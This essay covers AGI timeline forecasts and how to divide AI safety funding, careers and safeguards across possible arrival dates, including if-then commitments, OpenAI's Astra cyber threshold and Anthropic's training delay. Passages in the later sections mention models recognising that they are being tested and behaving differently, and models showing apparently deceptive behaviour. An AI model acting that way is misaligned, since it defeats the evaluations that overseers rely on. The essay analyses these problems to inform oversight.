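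Censoring also biases the record of recent forecasts, because scorers can already count the events that came earlier than forecast but not the ones that will come later. One possible example of a late event is Todd's forecast that the leading AI companies would be earning at a rate of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, which Todd thinks may prove too optimistic. The forecasts of 2025 will probably look less one-sided by 2030 than they do now.

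Forecasters have also corrected some of their errors. By the end of 2025, Todd had stopped making the two mistakes about trends, and became more accurate. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters, who had underestimated AI the most, raised their estimates of its impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. Anyone who now moves their forecasts earlier because past forecasts were too late may be correcting the same error twice.

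Kokotajlo's record shows the danger of extrapolating from past revisions. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* lists Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI: 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The median then moved later, to 2028 in February 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. Someone who expected it to keep moving later would soon have been wrong. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had shortened the forecast for a related milestone, the automation of programming, by more than a year, and in November the group settled on 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it immediately.

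## How to divide AI safety work among possible dates

Current forecasts of AGI range from 2027 to the 2050s, and people who work on AI safety have to commit money and years of their careers before anyone knows which forecast is right. They often plan for only one date, usually the median, which ignores how likely the other dates are and how much a piece of work would achieve if AGI arrived then.

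### Weighting each date by probability and effect

A planner can use the whole forecast by taking each possible date in turn and multiplying its probability by what one more unit of work would achieve if that date were true. Adding up the results gives the expected yield of the work:

expected yield = sum over all dates of (probability of the date × effect of one more unit of work)

Suppose a funder thinks transformative AI will arrive in 2029, 2035 or 2050. Quick work, such as testing today's models for dangerous behaviour, is most useful if it arrives in 2029, because today's models will resemble the dangerous ones and few other people will have had time to help. Slow work, such as training researchers, achieves nothing by 2029 but a great deal later.

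| | 2029 (30% likely) | 2035 (40%) | 2050 (30%) | Expected yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick work | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| Slow work | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2.40 |

If every dollar achieved as much as the first, the funder should spend everything on slow work. Usually the best projects get money first and later dollars achieve less. Suppose that results grow with the square root of spending, so that it takes four times the money to double them, and read the numbers in the table as what the whole budget would achieve on one kind of work. If the funder gives a share x to quick work, the total is

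1.45√x + 2.4√(1 − x)

This is highest when the last dollar achieves the same in both kinds of work, which happens when

x / (1 − x) = (1.45 / 2.4)² = 0.365

So 27% of the money should go to quick work. If the funder becomes more worried about early dates and changes the probabilities to 60, 25 and 15%, the expected yields become 2.125 and 1.35, and the share for quick work rises to 71%, leaving 29% for the other kind.

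A funder who planned only for the median date, 2035, would compare a yield of 1 for quick work with 3 for slow work and give quick work 10%. That is close to the right share under the first set of probabilities. But once the chance of 2029 passes 50%, the median becomes 2029, when slow work yields nothing, so the share for quick work jumps from 10% to 100%.

Funding both kinds of work matters much more than the exact split. A funder who can't choose between the two sets of probabilities could divide the money equally and still get within 3% of the best expected result under either set. Under the first set, spending everything on quick work would give up almost half of the best expected result.

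### Ord on waiting, and Cotton-Barratt on early dates

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord asked when work against threats to humanity's survival does the most good. His main reason for waiting was that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, a problem he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that another kind mattered more, that AI developers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

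Other work is worth more when it happens early. A change of direction helps more when more work remains, and new skills are useful for longer, which is why people usually get degrees at the start of their careers. Recruitment compounds, so an hour spent on it might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in stages, as a builder has to finish one storey before starting the next, and hiring more people at the end can't replace the missing years. Ord was least sure about this last effect, because examples from business suggested that it justified starting only a couple of years early.

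Ord therefore recommended a decade of mostly strategy, training and recruitment, with more research on specific risks after that. This advice relied on a recent survey in which experts' median forecast for roughly human-level AI was 2040, which seemed to leave at least 25 years.

Cotton-Barratt (2015) replied in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that uncertainty about the date is a reason to do more specific research early. If AI arrives soon, only the people already working on safety can prepare for it, but if it arrives in 50 years, many others will have helped. Because extra work achieves less as the total grows, a unit of work is worth more if AI arrives soon.

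Cotton-Barratt put this into a model in which the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of all the work ever done on it. One more unit then adds an amount proportional to 1 divided by that total. "Soon" meant within 20 years and "later" meant the 50 years after that. The value of work aimed at "soon", relative to work aimed at "later", is the product of three ratios, and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates of each. The medians were:

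- probability: AI soon is 0.22 times as likely as AI later;
- relevance: work done now fits the early case 1.5 times as well;
- crowding: the later problem will receive 10 times as much work in total.

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work aimed at the early case was about three times as valuable, even though that case was less than a quarter as likely.

A second model assumed that work on a problem attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase decades later. Expected future work on the later problem is then no longer a reason to favour the earlier one, and the comparison depends on how much work each has already received. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which makes the earlier problem 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as good a target as the later one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and weakly concluded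 that early dates deserved more attention.

The estimates varied too much to support anything stronger. For crowding alone they ran from 1.4 to 30, which moves the first model's answer from 0.46 to 9.9. The form of the model matters too. If the funder's results grew with the logarithm of spending, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, and not with its square root, quick work would get 38% of the money instead of 27%. (In 2015 "soon" meant before 2035, so it covered dates that people now call late.)

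### Whether early dates deserve extra weight

The dispute revived in 2026, when the dates in question were only a few years away. The main argument for favouring early dates is still neglect. A contributor to the discussion of *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* thought it more useful to be one researcher in a field of 300 than in a field of 1,500, and it is five times as useful by Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule. Early dates are also easier to plan for, because the companies, methods and politicians involved will probably be the same as today's.

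Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that the choice of dates should also depend on how likely catastrophe seems at each date. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may expect most of the risk to come from AI that arrives unusually early, before anyone is ready, and work on early dates could help prevent it. But someone who considers catastrophe almost certain if AI comes early should work on later dates, where success is more likely.

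The argument against giving early dates extra weight is that people can do little in two or three years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027 with full automation by 2035 or 2045. Later dates leave more time to recruit, start organisations and understand the problem. They also give governments longer to notice the danger, which helps but also leaves less for the present AI safety community to add.

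Taylor and MacAskill also ask how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover. AI that arrives in 2027 might let a small group seize power before institutions could react, while AI that arrives in 2045 is more likely to be controlled by an authoritarian government. Taylor estimates that preventing a takeover would be worth 29% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, and MacAskill estimates 54% more. Work aimed at 2027 would therefore have to reduce the risk of takeover by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable. They think experienced researchers who can start immediately probably meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well in a year, so they should aim closer to 2035.

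The percentages are weak evidence, because Taylor and MacAskill admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. The distinction between researchers and funders is more reliable, since it depends mainly on how long each needs to turn effort into results.

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 in *Broad Timelines*, objecting to treating any one date as settled. One example is Kokotajlo's forecast at the time, which gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. By that forecast, anyone who prepared only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

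In Ord's experience, books need about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving by then, so a new book keeps 80% of its value. This estimate is somewhat high, because a book that starts to have an effect in year five is worth less if AI arrives in year six than if it arrives in year 20. Ord also accepts that direct safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Even so, he guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

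Slow work may still have some value if AI comes early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that unfinished research could guide AI systems that take over the work. A half-developed theory could more plausibly help in this way than a half-trained student. If the funder's slow projects yielded 1 instead of 0 in 2029, the share for quick work would fall from 27% to 22%.

Neglect is a good reason to favour early dates, but the funder's yields of 3 for quick work in 2029 and 0.5 in 2050 already account for how many other people will be helping. Tripling the weight on 2029 because early dates are neglected would count neglect twice.

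### Preparing too early and preparing too late

People who prepare too early can waste work on the wrong problem or on methods that go out of date. As Ord points out, there were no large language models nine years ago. A detailed plan written then for controlling advanced AI would have described systems quite unlike today's.

They can also lose credibility. The *AI 2027* scenario got unusual attention for a forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the US vice-president appeared to refer to it in an interview. Kokotajlo moved his dates later before 2027 had begun, and Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser, felt misled. By November 2026 Kokotajlo's group again thought 2027 likely for a superhuman AI researcher, so moving the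 dates may turn out to have been a mistake.

*AI 2027* used that year because it was Kokotajlo's median when writing began, and changing a nearly finished draft to 2028 would have been a lot of work, a co-author explained in an online discussion of *Broad Timelines*. One critic wanted a later year so that the public wouldn't dismiss the whole subject once 2027 had passed. Another reader replied that it can be prudent to warn people about a serious risk that may come early, even if it probably won't. Ord addresses both concerns by suggesting a statement that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That range is harder to put in a headline, but it wouldn't be refuted if 2027 passed without transformative AI.

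Fear of embarrassment can also stop people from preparing when they should. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a 1% chance that AI arrives soon. That chance may justify work now, but the work will look foolish afterwards in most of the other 99% of cases, and few people want to spend 20 years on it.

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed limiting the harm from a false alarm by agreeing in advance to reconsider the focus on doom if 2028 feels much like 2025. Valentine couldn't say precisely what "much like" would mean, so people who disagree about the danger now could disagree in 2028 about whether the condition had been met. A condition based on something observable would leave less room for that disagreement.

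The harm from preparing too late is harder to limit. A funder who starts too early loses some money, but one who starts too late may need things that no amount of money can buy by then. Ord warns governments not to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude emergency measures will be left. Todd found that recent AI forecasts have mostly erred by predicting dates that were too late.

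### What to pay for now

How long a preparation can wait depends on its lead time, the time from the decision to start it until it takes effect. If training researchers takes five years, a programme has to start by 2030 to help in 2035. If a funder waits until 2032 for better evidence, the researchers won't be ready until 2037, however much the funder spends. Money for quick work can be held until it is needed.

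A small payment now can therefore be worthwhile because it keeps a larger choice open, a benefit economists call option value. Suppose a pilot training programme costs $2 million, and there is a 60% chance that the evidence will favour expanding it by 2029. If it does, having the pilot in place would let the funder expand three years sooner, which is worth $8 million. The expected gain is 0.6 × 8, or $4.8 million, so the pilot is worth its cost despite a 40% chance it will be wasted.

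Delaney uses option value to argue for concentrating on early dates. There will be time to make new plans if AI is further away than expected, but not if it is closer. Delaney makes an exception for work that nobody can rush at the end, such as building a community. So a funder can focus mostly on early dates and still start the slowest projects now.

Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, does roughly this. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes how it spreads its AI grants across many possible futures, while one team prepares for the possibility that AI arrives soon. Coefficient Giving raised its spending on technical safety research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Better AI models had made experiments more useful, as one would expect from Ord's nearsightedness argument, and progress now depended mainly on money and skilled people.

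Some of those people were available because of slow work begun years earlier. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The first group had five fellows, and MATS now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year. It reports that over 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. The funder picked this example because it succeeded, so it doesn't show what the average early grant achieved. But nobody who noticed the shortage of researchers in 2025 could have built the programme and trained its graduates that same year.

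*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a single funder who controls all the money the community has set aside for AI risk, but most funders are much smaller. The 27% for quick work in the example is a target for the whole community's spending. If other funders are already spending 50 of their 100 units on quick work, a newcomer with 10 units should give all 10 to slow work, because quick work's share of the total would still be well above 27%. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord recommended this kind of specialisation, in which different people work towards different dates. Ord suspects that the AI safety community already bets too heavily on early dates, but can't be sure. The newcomer would need to know how the field now divides its effort, and Delaney suggests that someone should find out.

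### A student choosing between a degree and a job

*Timelines to what?* (2026) compares starting a policy job in January 2027 with first taking a two-year master's degree. The degree would make the student 40% more effective each year until 2036, after which it would make no difference. If the median date for transformative AI is the end of 2033, the job gives seven years of work by that date and the degree gives five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is also seven, so the two options tie at the median.

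The essay then uses Greenblatt's rough figures for when the important decisions about AI will happen: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. Up to 2036, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree is slightly better. But if work before 2029 counts three times as much because so few people are doing it, the job's score rises to 90 and the degree's stays at 63.

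The result depends heavily on the multiplier of three, which is adapted from a survey about a slightly different question and, according to the essay, may be totally wrong. Any multiplier above 1.2 favours the job. The calculation also assumes that the student is fully effective from the first day. Many newcomers aren't, and *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* describes people who drop everything for urgent projects before they have the skills to contribute much. If the student achieves only half as much in the first two years, the job's score falls to 67.5, barely ahead of the degree.

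That post recommends that researchers write down the chance of AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042, make the best plan for each date, estimate what each plan would achieve, and follow the one with the highest product of chance and achievement. This is better than planning for the median, but it counts what each plan would achieve only for the date it was made for. With the funder's yields, and probabilities of 45% for 2029, 30% for 2035 and 25% for 2050, quick work scores 1.35 for 2029, while slow work scores 0.9 for 2035 and 1.0 for 2050. Quick work therefore appears better, but over all three dates slow work yields 1.9 and quick work only about 1.8.

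Another shortcut, from Delaney, is to plan for the 30th-percentile date, by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. The table compares it with the other rules, using the funder's original probabilities.

| Rule | Funder's share for quick work | Student's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the median date | 10% | tie |
| Plan for the 30th-percentile date | 100% | job |
| Weigh every date by probability and effect | 27% | job, if useful from the start |

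Planning for the 30th percentile date gives the student the same answer as the full calculation, but it works badly for the funder because that date is 2029, so slow work gets no funding. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and agrees that in theory people should weigh all the dates.

A longer degree makes the choice harder. Gleave, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, argues that a doctorate is usually a much better way to learn to develop and judge research ideas than independent research or engineering jobs, and that the field is short of people who can lead research. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* advises students to think more about whether they suit a particular doctorate than about the median date. The arithmetic supports this for students whose options are nearly equal, because gaining 60% from the degree instead of 40% changes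 the comparison more than a small shift in the forecast would.

Experience also affects which date a person should prepare for. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Todd pointed out that a new graduate and a senior government official have very different influence today. The official can change a policy this year and may never have more power than now, while the graduate's most influential years are probably a decade or more away. Even if they share the same forecast, the official would be right to prepare for an earlier date.

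## Tying safety measures to evidence instead of dates

The funder and the student had to choose without knowing when AGI would arrive. An AI company deciding how to protect a dangerous model is better placed, because it can watch its models improve. It can decide now what it will do when a model shows a particular ability, whether that happens in 2027 or 2045. An observable result that sets off an action agreed in advance is called a trigger.

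### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if a model has a certain capability, it will have specified safeguards in place, and that it will delay releasing or developing the model if those safeguards aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

Karnofsky's main example is advice on chemical and biological weapons. The safety measures apply once a model's advice could give an attacker with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a better than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The company may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent determined attackers from getting such advice. It must also make it very unlikely that terrorists can steal the model's weights. These are the numbers that make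 up a trained model, and anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. A company that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even store it.

Testers cannot give novices the model and see whether they produce a weapon. They can set novices harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive, so they more often ask the model exam questions in biology or chemistry. A model that does worse than an unaided person is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but one that does well may still be little help in a laboratory. Exam results can therefore suggest that a model is far from the level that triggers safety measures, but not that it has reached that level.

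People who disagree about when an AI capability will arrive can still agree on a commitment to add safeguards once tests detect it. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI's effects will take decades will expect the company to pay for little more than the tests. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might deserve this kind of preparation.

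### How OpenAI applied its hacking threshold

OpenAI has a set of rules of this kind, the Preparedness Framework, and in the summer of 2026 it applied them to the hacking abilities of a new model, Astra. The highest threshold, "Critical", covers a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

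On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). The company paused some internal work on the model and delayed its wider release. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the safeguards it was adding, including tighter security for its research systems and more monitoring of models' written reasoning. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that a broad release would follow soon, but that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

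OpenAI therefore acted 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion. If it had waited, its staff would have spent those weeks working on a Critical model under the old safeguards. But OpenAI set the threshold, judged whether Astra had met it and chose the response, so the arrangement relies heavily on the company's good faith.

### Warning time and lead time

A trigger is useful only if there is still time to act once it goes off. Warning time is the time between the trigger and the dangerous capability, and it has to exceed the safeguard's lead time:

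warning time > lead time

Suppose that a capability doubles every d months and that the trigger is set at a fraction f of the dangerous level. The capability then has to double log₂(1/f) times before it becomes dangerous, so

warning time = d × log₂(1/f)

If a capability doubles every four months and the trigger is set at a quarter of the dangerous level, two doublings remain, which gives eight months' warning. A safeguard that takes 12 months to build will be four months late, even if work starts on the day the trigger is reached.

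One remedy is to set the trigger earlier. A trigger at an eighth of the dangerous level gives exactly 12 months of warning, and one at a sixteenth gives 16, which leaves four months to spare. But an earlier trigger costs more, because the company starts paying for protection sooner and may never need it if progress stalls.

The other remedy is to do some of the work before the trigger. If the company spends six months designing the safeguard and hiring people in advance, the remaining six months of work fit into the eight months of warning. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to greatly speed up hiring to have a reasonable chance of finishing safeguards before it had models that needed them.

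Testing also uses up some of the warning time. If a company tests its models every three months and takes a month to interpret the results, up to four of the eight months may pass before anyone acts.

The table shows how the warning depends on the pace of progress, using METR's three doubling times for the length of software tasks AI can complete. (A dangerous capability could grow faster or slower than this.)

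| Doubling time | Warning from a trigger at a quarter of the dangerous level | Trigger needed for 12 months' warning |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 12.9 months | 28% of the dangerous level |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 8.6 months | 14% |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 5.9 months | 6% |

A company that chose its trigger using the longest trend would have just enough time to build a safeguard that takes 12 months if that trend held, but would be six months short if progress continued at the most recent pace.

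Planners who use triggers still need a forecast, but a much easier one. Suppose a capability is now at a sixty-fourth of the dangerous level, six doublings away, and the trigger is set two doublings before that level. If each doubling takes eight months instead of the expected four, the forecast date is wrong by two years, but the trigger still gives two doublings of warning, which now last 16 months instead of eight. Planners need to forecast only how long those last two doublings will take, and they will have recent data by then. However, misjudging the dangerous level does as much harm with a trigger as with a date. If a model is dangerous at half the assumed level, planners lose one of the two doublings of warning.

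### Sudden jumps and missed abilities

The formula assumes steady growth, but a new training method could take a model from below the trigger to above the dangerous level between two tests, with no warning. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not reached the company's higher biology threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

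A company can reduce this risk by testing a model during training and not releasing it until the results are in. Testing would catch a jump in capability before customers could use the model, but by then the model would already exist and could be stolen. The company therefore has to have its security against theft ready before it knows whether a jump has occurred.

Tests can also miss an ability that a model already has if testers prompt it badly or give it too few tools, and later improvements can add abilities to a model that has already passed. Models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust. Skilled testers and an early trigger reduce these problems, but Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. Tests can also overstate a model's ability when it has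 memorised similar problems.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) objects to waiting for evidence of danger at all. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. In the formula, this means the lead time may be longer than planned. Westover adds that spies could steal a company's methods before it has built anything dangerous, and that governments may need more time to negotiate an international agreement than a late trigger would give them. Westover proposes limits that would apply immediately, such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research.

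Westover is right that an agreement that takes years to negotiate can't wait for a trigger that gives eight months' warning. The case for acting before a trigger is weaker for safeguards a company can build in a few months. Restrictions that start immediately can also come far too early. Westover accepts that risk because the AI Futures Project expects dangerous AI soon, but someone who expects it in 2050 would have less reason to accept it.

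### Companies that change their own rules

A company can change a threshold it set for itself. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic replaced the policy with a substantially different version in February 2026. Anthropic had already made smaller changes. In March 2025, it split its threshold for AI research into two, one for automating entry-level work and one for dramatically accelerating progress. It later widened the group of insiders whom its security measures did not have to stop.

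OpenAI's rules appear to have changed too. In 2024, Karnofsky described them as allowing further development only if a model's risk was "high" or below with safeguards in place. In 2026, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical and released it with stronger safeguards. The release may still be consistent with the 2024 rule, because that rule concerned the risk left after safeguards, while the Critical classification describes what Astra can do.

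Some changes to safety commitments are reasonable. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that the tests and safeguards of the time could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company has learned something or is avoiding an expensive promise, especially if it changes the rule just before the rule would apply. Karnofsky also suggests that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause releasing a company from its promise if a less careful rival was close to overtaking it. This may make companies more willing to sign, but it weakens the promise in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

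*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes holding companies to the triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as a model showing what looks like deceptive behaviour. Models have since done this, so the post concludes that companies should pause. Triggers are easy to pick after they have been met, and a company could have argued for years over what "looks like" deception. Still, the argument is a good reason to set precise thresholds well in advance, since people may get used to a capability that would once have alarmed them.

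### Anthropic's six-week delay

When a safeguard is going to be late, a company can also gain time by slowing down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, announced two steps Anthropic was taking alone. It had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

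Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the six-week delay, which he called "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another thought an employee would expose a false claim because it would be so serious.

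The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. Later models still lose little time because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Anthropic gets six more weeks to protect its next model but only a few more days to prepare for the more dangerous models after it, so a safeguard that was going to be four months late for those models will still be about four months late.

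The 14-day wait matters more because it applies to every new frontier model. Amodei also proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The table compares its results with Lifland's, which are for two earlier milestones. All the figures assume that companies keep to the wait as AI increasingly automates its own development.

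| Wait after each model | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later, for 60 days |

The two analyses aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two, and all of these delays are much shorter. The mathematician Olle Häggström harshly criticized the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). But Amodei called the wait an experiment and a "first small step",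 and Lifland thinks it is useful practice for longer ones.

### Measures that help whatever the date

Some measures are worth starting without waiting for a trigger because they help no matter when dangerous AI arrives. In the funder's example, a measure that yielded 2 at every date would yield more than quick work under one set of probabilities and more than slow work under the other.

Security is the clearest case of a measure that a company can't put in place quickly after an alarming test. Protecting a model's weights takes many different practices, and a weakness in one can undo the rest. Karnofsky expects strong security to help even against risks that nobody has thought of yet, but it can't stop a customer from misusing a model through the company's own service.

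Amodei wants the law to make companies publicly disclose serious incidents involving their frontier models. Such reporting is worth having early because each report could help others judge which capabilities are dangerous and where to set triggers for safety measures, though a report comes only after something has gone wrong.

Outside testing addresses the problem of companies judging themselves. Amodei proposes mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, and independent evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Lifland supports both, along with Amodei's proposal on risk assessments and incidents, despite thinking companies should pause AI research as soon as possible. Outside testers still have to rely on imperfect tests.

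General resilience means making society harder to harm, whichever model an attacker uses. Karnofsky points out that restricting access to key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might prevent an attacker from making a weapon even with expert advice. Installing software fixes faster would have closed the Firefox flaws exploited in Epoch's test. Security and testing at the leading companies can't protect anyone from a developer that takes no precautions, and there will be more such developers as each capability becomes cheaper to reproduce. Resilience still helps against them, but it depends on laboratories, suppliers and software users worldwide, so it probably has the longest lead time of the four measures.

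### Laws that start on a fixed date

Karnofsky thought voluntary promises alone wouldn't hold up under commercial pressure. In September 2024 he suggested that in about two years governments might be able to base regulations on if-then commitments. GovAI reports that California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act have already drawn on the companies' frameworks.

Laws usually take effect on a fixed date, however capable AI is by then. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model Astra had Critical hacking abilities. European legislators had chosen the date two years earlier and could not have known how close it would fall to such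 an announcement. If AI had progressed a little faster, such a model would have arrived before the Commission had these powers.

Nobody can dispute whether a fixed date has arrived, and companies and regulators know how long they have to prepare. Fixed dates therefore suit measures that take a long time to set up and do little harm if they are early, such as hiring government testers or requiring companies to report incidents. A trigger based on evidence is better for restrictions that do more harm if they are early, such as a ban on releasing a model, which could deprive people of years of benefits. A legislature can combine the two by setting a date for a testing agency to open and letting the agency's results trigger the restrictions.
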